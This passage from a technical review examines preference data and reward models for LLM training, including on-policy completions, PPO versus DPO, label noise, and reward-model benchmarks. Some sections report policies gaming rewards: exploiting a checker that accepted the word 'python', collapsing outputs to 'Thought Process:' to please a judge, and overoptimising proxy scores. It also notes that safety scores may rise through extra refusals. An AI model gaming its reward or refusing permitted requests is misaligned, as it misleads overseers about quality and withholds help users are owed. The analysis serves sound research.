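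Pan and colleagues tested the idea by replacing a tenth or a fifth of their UltraFeedback pairs. For each selected prompt, they sampled eight completions from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest score from the Skywork reward model. They paired it with the existing chosen completion, labeling the higher-scoring of the two as chosen and the other as rejected.

| Original pairs | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
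|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best / low | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Best / low | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Best / low | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Medium / worst | 0% | 26.7 | 78.6 | 58.0 |
| Medium / worst | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Medium / worst | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy completions add to the benefit of good data but can't make up for poor data. They report a gain from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen completions and from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. But 25.8 is the result for their low/worst pairs, while the reward score they list beside it belongs to the medium tier. The table above uses the medium/worst result as the baseline, which reduces the gain from 1.9 points to 1.0.

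The change of baseline strengthens their conclusion on AlpacaEval 2 and weakens it elsewhere. At a 10% share, GSM8K rises by 1.4 points with either kind of data, and TruthfulQA falls by 1.9 points with the good data and 1.8 with the poor data. AlpacaEval 2 is therefore the only benchmark where the benefit clearly depends on the quality of the original data.

The replacement rule also makes the comparison uneven. When the chosen completion is the best of a varied pool, the policy's sample will probably lose to it and become the rejected completion. The sample will win more often against a mediocre chosen completion. The good-data runs may therefore mostly test on-policy rejected completions, and the poor-data runs on-policy chosen ones. Replacing pairs also changed the quality gap. A fairer control would insert, in the same positions, completions from another model with the same reward scores.

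It is also unclear why replacing about 4,200 pairs added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 while replacing twice as many added no more. Citing the Tülu 3 report and a 2025 paper by Deng and colleagues, Pan and colleagues expected heavy use of on-policy data to make training unstable, so they kept the share of replaced pairs low. Their results show no sign of instability at 20%, but they don't show at what share the benefit would end.

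Newer experiments with only on-policy completions show that such pairs can work, but not that they beat equally good pairs from other sources. Training on a model's own samples helped a lot in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, but only slightly when Geng and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B's own completions as the chosen ones. The two studies used different benchmarks and also selected completions differently. Xiao and colleagues took the highest-scoring of many samples, whereas Geng and colleagues took a single completion that represented the model's usual level. SFT on Geng and colleagues' chosen completions lowered the average by 1.2 points, so training on the policy's own completions did not help without rejected completions for comparison.

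### PPO against DPO on equal data

PPO is on-policy throughout. Ivison and colleagues compared it with DPO on five datasets, giving both algorithms the same labelled pairs and prompts. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Dataset | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
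| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Mean | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.7 |

PPO scored higher on every dataset, which is better evidence than the small mean gain of 0.7 points alone. The category means are less reliable. Ivison and colleagues list safety among the abilities that PPO improves most, but the entire safety gain comes from Chatbot Arena, and PPO did slightly worse on safety with three of the other four datasets.

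Part of PPO's advantage on some datasets may come from changing the model less than DPO does. On Nectar, DPO raised truthfulness by 11.5 points over the SFT model but cut coding by 6.1, while PPO raised truthfulness by only 3.5 and barely changed coding. On the Chatbot Arena votes, safety fell half as much with PPO as with DPO. Running DPO with a stronger KL penalty or for less time might have had some of the same effect without on-policy completions. UltraFeedback doesn't fit this pattern, since PPO improved both truthfulness and coding more than DPO did there.

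PPO also appears to have drawn out an ability the policy already had. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO-trained policies were far more likely to work through maths and reasoning problems step by step, even without worked examples in the prompt. PPO can make step-by-step completions common if the policy samples them and they score well, whereas DPO can make them more frequent only if the dataset favours them or the policy generalises from other pairs.

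Comparing PPO with DPO can't isolate the benefit of on-policy completions, because PPO also adds an explicit reward model and uses a different optimiser. It also generates many more completions during training, which takes much more compute. A cleaner test would keep DPO and the reward model fixed and change only the source of the completions, with their quality matched.

### The conflict that remains

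Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues disagree about the effect of better chosen completions, even though they started from the same SFT model and used the same algorithm. Their choice of benchmarks probably doesn't explain the disagreement either. Pan and colleagues rely mostly on AlpacaEval 2, but in their two-by-two experiment, chosen quality also mattered more on MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K. With a similar quality gap between chosen and rejected completions, better chosen completions raised the average of those three tests by 2.3 points when the gap was large and 2.0 when it was small. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen completions identical raised the average by only 0.2 and 0.3 points.

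The quality of the policy's own completions could explain some of the conflict. Geng and colleagues saw gains level off only once the chosen completions matched the policy's own in quality. Pan and colleagues don't report how Tülu-3-8B-SFT's own completions score with the Skywork model, so their low-quality sets could lie below that level. Their tier experiment gives this some support. Moving the chosen completions from the medium to the high tier raised the average of the four benchmarks other than AlpacaEval 2 by 1.8 points. Moving from high to best added only 0.8 points despite a much larger step in reward score, which is compatible with gains levelling off.

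The AlpacaEval 2 results are harder to reconcile. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, raising the quality of the chosen completions from high to best added 5.6 points. Yet Geng and colleagues got a higher win rate by training on Qwen 3B's completions than on the higher-rated ones in the original Tülu 3 data. Those two datasets differ in length as well as chosen quality, with the Qwen completions averaging 709 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 444 for the Tülu 3 ones.

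The experiments may disagree mainly because the researchers obtained better completions in different ways. Pan and colleagues selected individual completions by reward score, and AlpacaEval's judge may give high scores to the same kinds of text as the reward model. Geng and colleagues mostly switched to a larger source model, which changes style and knowledge along with quality and may produce text less like the policy's own.

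An experiment could separate these explanations with four datasets, taking the chosen completions from either Qwen 3B or Qwen 72B, and either at random or by picking the best of several samples. The rejected completions would have to be selected so that the gap between chosen and rejected is the same in all four datasets, and the final judge should be unrelated to the reward model that picks the best samples. If picking the best helps with both sources while the larger model adds nothing, Pan and colleagues would be right about selection and Geng and colleagues about source models. If neither helps under the unrelated judge, the gains in Pan and colleagues' experiments probably depend substantially on what the Skywork model scores highly.

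## How much label error training can absorb

The experiments on completions varied the texts and used a single judge, reward model or rule to supply the labels. Other researchers have kept the completions fixed and corrupted a known share of the labels. Training can average out a surprising number of random labeling errors, but not errors that are all biased in the same direction.

### What random flips do to a preference

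Suppose a share $p$ of labellers truly prefers completion A to completion B, and accidents flip a share $e$ of all labels. In the dataset, A then wins with probability

$$\tilde p=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=e+(1-2e)\,p$$

With $p=0.8$ and $e=0.2$, the observed share is 0.68. The score difference that a reward model should learn is the log-odds of this share, so it falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

The completion that most people prefer still gets more than half the labels as long as the label error rate $e$ is below 0.5, because $\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2e)(p-\tfrac12)$. At 0.5, both completions are equally likely to be labeled as preferred, and above 0.5 the one that fewer people prefer gets most of the labels.

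With enough data, a reward model trained on such labels would still rank each pair correctly, but with smaller margins. In PPO, this strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. At $\beta=1$, a score difference of 1.39 makes the optimal policy multiply the odds of A over B by 4.0, while a difference of 0.75 multiplies them by only 2.1. A developer could lower $\beta$ to compensate, but the margins don't all shrink by the same factor. The observed share of labels favoring one completion can't exceed $1-e$, so at $e=0.2$ a unanimous preference looks like an 80% preference.

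Smaller margins also take more labels to detect. With $n$ labels on a pair, chance moves the observed share by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, while the margin is $(1-2e)(p-\tfrac12)$. To keep their ratio constant, $n$ must grow in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$.

| Flip rate | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed, relative to clean labels | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 | 100 |

These factors are accurate for close pairs. The factors for clear preferences are somewhat larger, because clean labels on them vary so little. At a 20% flip rate, the 80% preference above needs 3.8 times as many labels as it would with no flips. Most datasets have only one label per pair, but the same reasoning applies approximately because a reward model pools evidence across similar pairs.

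*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a related result for DPO and similar methods, in a simplified setting where the policy chooses between two one-token answers. The guarantee holds as long as the flip rate $e$ is below one half by at least a multiple of $\sqrt{\log N/N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs, so $N$ must grow as $1/(1-2e)^2$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Within that limit, the bound on the policy's error doesn't depend on the flip rate.

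### Errors that lean one way

Suppose 60% of careful readers prefer a short completion to a long one, but hurried labellers favour length, which adds 1.0 to the log-odds that they choose the long one. They then choose the short one only 36% of the time. With more of these labels, the reward model learns the wrong ranking more reliably. If labellers favour a confident tone, the reward model could likewise learn to rank fluent but false completions too highly.

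Model judges can have strong biases of this kind too, as AlpacaEval's uncorrected win rates for verbose completions showed.

Even a low overall error rate can be harmful if the errors favor the same trait. A length bias might flip only a tenth of the labels, but all of those labels train the reward model to prefer longer completions. The policy can then write longer completions, so the error affects a larger share of its output than of the original dataset.

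### Flipping labels on fixed completions

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) fills much of the gap left by Ivison and colleagues' subset study, because it varies only the labels. Gao and colleagues sampled eight completions per prompt from an SFT model with 770 million parameters and grouped them at random into four pairs. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering users in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. A reward model with 11 billion parameters provided the labels that counted as correct, and was later used to measure how often the trained policy beat the SFT model. Gao and colleagues corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained with DPO, and repeated each run five to ten times.

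Raising the error rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The policy beat the SFT model more than half the time at 45% error, but not at 50%. The sample-size factor predicts a curve of this shape. With a fixed dataset, raising the share of flipped labels from 0 to 10% is like losing about a third of the pairs, while raising it from 40% to 45% is like losing three quarters of the pairs that remained at 40%.

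The flat part of the curve also fits Geng and colleagues' finding that relabelling a fifth of their pairs barely changed the average score.

Gao and colleagues corrupted the labels in three ways: flipping them at random, making mistakes more likely on pairs of similar quality, and adding random error to each completion's score. The three methods did similar harm at equal error rates, and they conclude that the harm depends on the error rate and not the type of error. But none of the methods favours completions with a particular feature, such as greater length, so the conclusion doesn't extend to systematic errors.

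A stronger KL penalty didn't repair the damage. Discarding close pairs helped against the second and third kinds of error, even when it removed more than half the data. But the filter relied on the true reward scores, which a developer wouldn't have.

The fall in win rate is only partly an effect of misleading comparisons, because flipped labels also lower the average quality of the chosen completions. Gao and colleagues used only one source of completions, so they couldn't test whether accurate labels matter more when the completions are better.

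### Three measures for a preference dataset

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, propose comparing datasets by how much a reward model gains from more pairs, how well it withstands flipped labels, and how different the two completions in each pair are. They trained reward models on four public datasets but did not train any policies. The table gives the share of its peak accuracy that each reward model kept with 30% of the labels flipped.

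| Dataset | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |

Shen and colleagues overstate the case when they call all four datasets extremely noise invariant, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A reward model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps nine tenths of it ends at 63%, which means it has lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

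The scaling results allow a rough check of the sample-size factor. On SafeRLHF, doubling the number of pairs raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%. Flipping 30% of labels should lower accuracy as much as dividing the dataset by 6.25, which is the same as halving it about 2.6 times. At that rate, accuracy would fall by 6% to 12%. The measured losses on SafeRLHF range from 6% to 15%. The estimate is crude, but random flips seem to affect accuracy much as a smaller dataset would.

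More data didn't always help outside the dataset's domain. On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for reward models, models trained on 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs scored higher than those trained on 140,000 HH-RLHF pairs. For the third measure, Shen and colleagues compared the completions' embeddings, numerical summaries of their meaning. Training on pairs with dissimilar completions often helped the 350-million-parameter reward model but made little difference to larger ones.

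They also found that flipped labels pushed the reward models' predicted probabilities towards 0.5, as the formula implies. This hardly changes accuracy, which depends only on which completion scores higher. But PPO uses the size of the scores, so a reward model can keep most of its accuracy and still give the policy a weaker signal.

### Correcting labels with a small clean sample

A developer who knows how often each kind of mistake occurs can correct for it. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do this for labels that rate single completions as good or bad. (They are a different team from the Pan and colleagues who studied DPO data.) Let $\mu$ be the chance that a good completion gets a bad label, and $\nu$ the chance that a bad one gets a good label. Then

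$$P(\text{labelled good})=(1-\mu-\nu)\,P(\text{truly good})+\nu$$

which is the earlier formula when both rates equal $e$. The correction replaces the loss on a completion labelled good with

$$\tilde\ell(\text{good})=\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell(\text{good})-\mu\,\ell(\text{bad})}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

and treats bad labels in the same way. With both rates at 0.2, this is 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over the random flips, it equals the loss on clean labels. The correction removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost information, and the larger weights make each training step noisier.

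Label error rates are usually unknown and probably differ between completions. CleanRM estimates them with a small network, using a clean sample that is 5% of the training data. It adjusts the estimates until the corrected labels are distributed across similar texts much as the clean labels are.

Pan, Yang and colleagues tested this on three datasets, flipping labels at rates that depended on the text. On HelpSteer, a reward model trained without correction predicted the clean labels worse than a constant guess, with an $R^2$ of −0.19, where 1 is perfect prediction. Correcting for label errors by assuming one error rate for every completion raised the $R^2$ to 0.10, and estimating separate rates raised it to 0.34.

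They then trained policies against reward models built on noisy SafeRLHF labels. The algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several completions to a prompt and scores each against the group's average. These are the safety scores on three tests of harmful behaviour:

| Policy | Test | No correction | Best rival method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
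| Qwen3 8B | FFT | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3 8B | DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FFT | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

The gains are large, and in all six rows the policies rank in the same order as their reward models did on clean SafeRLHF labels. So label errors can considerably harm the policy. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained with fully clean labels, so it isn't clear how much of the harm CleanRM repaired. A reward model trained on the clean 5% alone would also have been a useful control. These scores cover only safety, which a policy might improve by refusing more requests.

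### Corrupting the reward on maths problems

When a task has a known answer, a program can supply the reward, and researchers can corrupt that reward by an exact amount. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B with PPO on 57,000 maths problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They reversed the reward of every completion for a random share of the questions.

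With accurate rewards, the policy's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9%. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, it still reached 72.0%. Training collapsed at 50%, where the rewards carry no information. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed earlier, at 30%.

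Another run suggests that training a Qwen model on maths is a lenient test of tolerance to label error. Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking answers. The policy peaked at 70.2%, within six points of the run with accurate rewards, before its reasoning grew too long to finish. They infer that reinforcement learning mostly draws out reasoning the model acquired in pretraining. If so, the model's tolerance of reversed rewards is weak evidence about tasks where the policy must learn from the reward which completions are good.

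*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes the claim that training is robust to label errors. Zhu and Kang examined an earlier dataset whose answer keys were supposedly all wrong, and found that at least 16% were right. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on problems with wrong keys. The model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained with correct keys, and no better than when trained with a reward for putting the answer in the right format.

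They also corrected 600 training examples that ask a model to turn a question into a database query. Human annotators had made mistakes in 62% of them. Training on the uncorrected versions gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy across five base models.

Both sets of results can be right. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, so correct answers still earned more on average. In Zhu and Kang's maths experiment, the wrong answer keys came from the model's own outputs, so the reward reinforced mistakes it was already prone to make. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the studies on similar grounds, arguing that the structure of an error matters more than its frequency.

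The most damaging errors are those that the policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly accepted completions containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A similar loophole that worked only half the time did not cause similar harm, because the policy gained too little from using it.

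### How far this carries over to reward models

The maths experiments reversed rewards at random. When a learned reward model scores a completion wrongly, it gives that completion the same wrong score every time, and it probably makes similar mistakes on similar texts. If the policy can produce text that the reward model overrates, reinforcement learning will tend to make that text more common.

This is true even if the original label errors were random. Some average out when the reward model trains, and the rest leave it with fixed errors. A policy's tolerance of random rewards is therefore a poor guide to how well PPO will cope with a reward model trained on noisy labels. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that shows the danger of fixed errors. A model judge tended to accept generic opening phrases, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

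Lv and colleagues tested learned reward models on open-ended questions from HelpSteer3, using GPT-4o to compare the resulting policies on 200 prompts. The policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model had a win rate 4 percentage points above its loss rate against the policy trained with a 75%-accurate one, and 25 points above against the policy trained with a 65%-accurate one. With 200 prompts, the sampling error on such a margin can be as large as 7 points, so the 4-point result is compatible with either no difference or a sizeable one. The three reward models came from different stages of one training run, so they differed in how much they had learnt, not in how noisy their labels were.

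Corrections that assume uniform errors have also worked better on artificial noise than on real reward models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that corrected training stayed close to training on clean rewards when 10% of wrong answers were accepted and 20% of right ones rejected at random. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applied a similar correction to a learned reward model on programming problems. Accuracy rose from 9.0% to 10.5% for one small model and from 8.6% to 8.7% for another.

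How much error a developer can tolerate in a reward model also depends on how they use it. According to *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), training averages noisy rewards over many samples, while best-of-N depends on the single highest score. Suppose only one of 16 completions is correct and a checker gets 20% of its verdicts wrong. The correct completion still receives four times the reward of a wrong one on average, so training favors it. But about three wrong completions will also pass, and a random pick from those that pass is correct only about a quarter of the time. Developers who use best-of-N to select chosen completions for DPO face this problem.

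### When disagreement is not error

Human and model judges both disagree with reference labels often enough for these effects to matter. Gao and colleagues collected rates from earlier papers, including these:

| Judge | Task | Labels that differ from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions | 19–37% |
| Language models | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| Language models | Reddit summaries | 22% |
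| Language models | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 28–30% |
| Reward models | Reddit summaries | 21–27% |
| Reward models | Answers from WebGPT, a web-browsing model | 35% |

Agreement between people is similar. Shen and colleagues cite 76% for summaries, close to the 72.6% among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors.

These figures measure agreement, not error. If every pair has a right answer and two labellers err independently at rate $e$, they agree with probability $A=(1-e)^2+e^2$. An agreement of 72.6% then implies that each labeller is wrong 16% of the time. Rearranging gives $(1-2e)^2=2A-1$, so the sample-size factor $1/(1-2e)^2$ equals $1/(2A-1)$, or 2.2 here.

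But the same 72.6% would result if nobody made mistakes and each pair divided people 84 to 16 by taste. Every label would then reflect the labeler's real preference, and the Bradley–Terry model should learn the 84 to 16 split. Treating the minority's labels as noise would make the reward model favor the majority's choice more strongly than the people it is meant to represent do.

Pan, Yang and colleagues blur the distinction between labelling mistakes and real differences of opinion in one of their own examples. One completion offers practical help and the other offers empathy, and both are reasonable. The researchers treat the practical one as the true preference, so a label from someone who values empathy more counts as noise. CleanRM would then remove that difference of opinion along with the mistakes, and the opinion it keeps would depend on who labelled the clean sample.

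Repeated judgements can help to distinguish labelling mistakes from differences in values. If labellers change their minds when they see the same pair again, or after someone points out a factual error, the first label was probably a mistake. Disagreement that persists among careful labellers is more likely to reflect different values. Majority voting reduces random mistakes, but on questions of taste it just hides the minority view.

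Judges can share a bias, so high agreement among them doesn't prove accuracy either. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models, used together as judges, were worth only about two independent votes.

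## How reward models are assessed

The most direct way to assess a reward model is to train a policy with it, but this also takes the most compute. Developers therefore compare reward models using tests that need less compute, but each test omits something that can matter in training.

### Accuracy on a fixed test set

The cheapest test is accuracy on a fixed set of labelled completions. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) defines it so that a prompt can have several worse completions, all of which the preferred one has to outscore. On $n$ prompts, accuracy is

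$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\Big[r(x_i,y_i^+)>\max_k\, r(x_i,y_{i,k}^-)\Big]$$

where $y_i^+$ is the preferred completion, the $y_{i,k}^-$ are the worse ones, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With one worse completion per prompt, this is pairwise accuracy. It requires only labels and no true scores, which largely explains its popularity.

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used test of this kind. It has about 3,000 prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected completion. Among later benchmarks, RM-Bench tests whether a reward model's scores respond to small changes in content but not to changes in style, RMB spans 49 real-world scenarios, and AceMath-RewardBench covers maths, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025).

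*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users, and most prompts come with one correct completion and three incorrect ones. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Some of that drop comes from the format, since a reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would rank the correct completion above all three incorrect ones only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Malik and colleagues also suspect that developers had tuned their reward models to the original benchmark, because scores on the two versions agreed less for other teams' models than for the ones Malik and colleagues trained.

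Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, but the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2 does. Each of its prompts, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", has several correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.6 for green and 1.0 for brown meet both conditions. If green scored 1.2, the order would still be right, but a model trained with PPO would gain much more reward by switching from "green" to "red" (1.8) than from "brown" to "green" (0.2).

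Accuracy also depends on who supplied the labels. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called PPE, half of which consists of 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users. The best dedicated reward model reported on that half, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6% of the votes, and a panel of language models matched 68.6%. Voters often disagree with one another, so even an excellent reward model would probably fall well short of 100%.

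The completions in the test set may also differ from those the policy writes in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on such a test set can mislead, because reinforcement learning uses the reward model only on the policy's own completions.

### Two reward models with equal accuracy

Accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, but in best-of-N some errors matter far more than others. Suppose a policy writes five completions, A to E, with true quality 9, 8, 6, 4 and 2. That gives ten pairs. Two reward models each rank seven pairs correctly:

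- The first ranks them D, A, B, C, E. All three of its errors come from overrating D.
- The second ranks them A, B, E, D, C. Its errors are all among the three worst completions.

Both reward models have an accuracy of 70%. The table shows the true quality of the completion each model picks, averaged over all the ways of drawing N of the five completions.

| N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
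| First reward model | 5.8 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Second reward model | 5.8 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Perfect reward model | 5.8 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 9.0 |

With two completions to choose from, the reward models are almost equally useful. With all five, the first picks a completion of quality 4, which is worse than a random choice, and the second picks the best. The first row is a small example of overoptimisation. Quality improves at first, then falls because a larger sample is more likely to include the one completion that the reward model overrates.

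### Best-of-N with an independent judge

In a best-of-N test, the reward model scores N completions from a policy, and a separate judge rates the one with the highest score. The judge can be a person, another model or, for maths and code, a program that checks the answer. Plotting the average rating against N shows how the result changes as the reward model selects from more completions.

The other half of PPE works this way. Frick and colleagues took 2,555 prompts from benchmarks with checkable answers and collected 32 completions to each prompt from one of four language models. They dropped prompts on which nearly all the completions were right or nearly all were wrong, since the choice of reward model would make little difference. For each curve, they recorded its highest point, its value at N = 32, and its average distance from a perfect selector. On MBPP Plus, a set of Python problems,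 many curves rose and then fell.

Best-of-N sampling reveals a reward model's errors on the completions it scores highest, which pairwise accuracy can hide, but not its errors on text that the original policy almost never writes. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) gives the KL divergence between best-of-N and the original policy as $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and 2.5 for 32. Frick and colleagues consider the divergence at 32 samples comparable to PPO's, but PPO can move much further from the original policy if the KL penalty is weak.

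The judge also has to be independent of the reward model, or a bias they share will look like quality.

### A gold reward model in place of people

People are too slow to judge thousands of completions at every stage of training, so researchers, including Morimura and colleagues, often replace them with a "gold" reward model, usually a large one. They then train policies against other reward models, called proxies, and check how the gold score changes. Wen and colleagues trace this design to a 2022 paper on overoptimisation by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton.

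Because the gold model can score any text, researchers can also train a policy directly against it, and so measure how much is lost by using the proxy. Wen and colleagues calculate

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, and the other two are policies trained against the proxy and the gold model. If the starting policy averages 2.0, the gold-trained one 5.0 and the proxy-trained one 3.5, the proxy has delivered half the possible improvement.

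A gold model makes its own mistakes, and a proxy with a similar design and training data will probably share some of them. A policy that exploits a shared mistake therefore gets a higher gold score in the simulation, even though people would see no improvement.

### Training a policy with each reward model

The most direct test of reward models is to train one policy with each, keeping the starting policy, prompts and settings the same, and then compare the finished policies. The result reflects everything that happens in training, including whether the policy learns to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. But as Wen and colleagues point out, a poor result doesn't show whether the reward model or the training is at fault. The ranking of the reward models may also change with a different policy or algorithm.

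Frick and colleagues tested nine reward models by using each to train a policy with DPO. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 completions to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, each reward model picked its top-scoring completion as the chosen response and one of its lower-ranked completions as the rejected one. They put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes, including votes on three untrained models. The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, with a margin of error of about 10 points each. Four of the nine reward models brought no measurable improvement over the starting model, which was rated 1178.

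### How well the cheaper scores predict the result

Three teams have calculated how closely the scores that take fewer resources to obtain correlate with later performance. The table gives the Pearson correlations, where 1 means that performance rises in a straight line with the score and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Study | Reward models | Score | Later use | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
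| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes | DPO, judged by voters | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Accuracy on RewardBench | Best-of-N, judged by gold model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Accuracy on RewardBench | PPO, judged by gold model | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 on seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | RewardBench 2 | PPO, average of nine benchmarks | Low |

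Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in predicting human votes was the best predictor of the rating of the policy trained with it. It beat every other measure they tried, including how well the reward model ranked the 20 language models that wrote the completions. The correlation was 0.77, but with only nine reward models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Picking the best of many measures also tends to overstate the correlation, and voters on the same site supplied both the test labels and the final ratings.

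Such figures can depend heavily on a single model. The correlation between accuracy on the prompts with checkable answers and the ratings is 0.60 when recalculated from the published scores, but it falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B, which ranked first on both. InternLM2-7B-Reward ranked only 44% of the MBPP Plus pairs correctly, worse than guessing, but produced the policy with the third-highest rating.

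RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings in this experiment. Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so the range of scores was narrow. The result suggests that RewardBench could no longer separate good reward models from very good ones, but it doesn't show that higher scores are harmful.

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 combinations but far fewer independent observations. In many combinations, the gold model had learnt from noisier labels than the proxy. Proxies with similar accuracy often produced quite different results, especially under PPO.

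Wen and colleagues also looked for test pairs that would predict better. For PPO, the most informative pairs combined one of the best completions with a middling one, while for best-of-N they combined a middling completion with a poor one. The researchers think this is because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring text, where the reward model has to distinguish good completions from excellent ones. Taking the test completions from the starting policy made less difference than one might expect. Rank correlations rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and fell for best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64. Unfamiliar completions may still be a problem, because a policy's outputs change during training.

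Wen and colleagues also calculate what accuracy would imply in an ideal case, in which a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent random noise and both follow normal distributions. Let $d$ be the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the score. A completion that scores one point above average is then, on average, $d$ points better than average. They solve for accuracy numerically, but it has a simple form:

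$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt d$$

At 70% accuracy, $d$ is 0.35, so about a third of any increase in score is real. At 80% it is 0.65, and at 90% it is 0.90. In this ideal case, true quality never falls as the score rises, but in the experiments it sometimes fell. With one gold model, the gold score hardly dropped however large N became, while with another it declined for nearly every proxy. Real errors are therefore not just independent noise, and accuracy doesn't measure how they are distributed.

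Malik and colleagues have by far the largest sample for best-of-N, with 113 reward models. These models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain than among a few strong ones. Individual parts of the benchmark were also informative, and maths accuracy predicted results on maths and coding tests.

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's benchmark score only weakly predicted policy quality when they trained Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Reward models with very low scores produced weaker policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced poor policies because they were built on a different base model from the policy or trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues report the same problem with other benchmarks.

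### Correct labels for the wrong reasons

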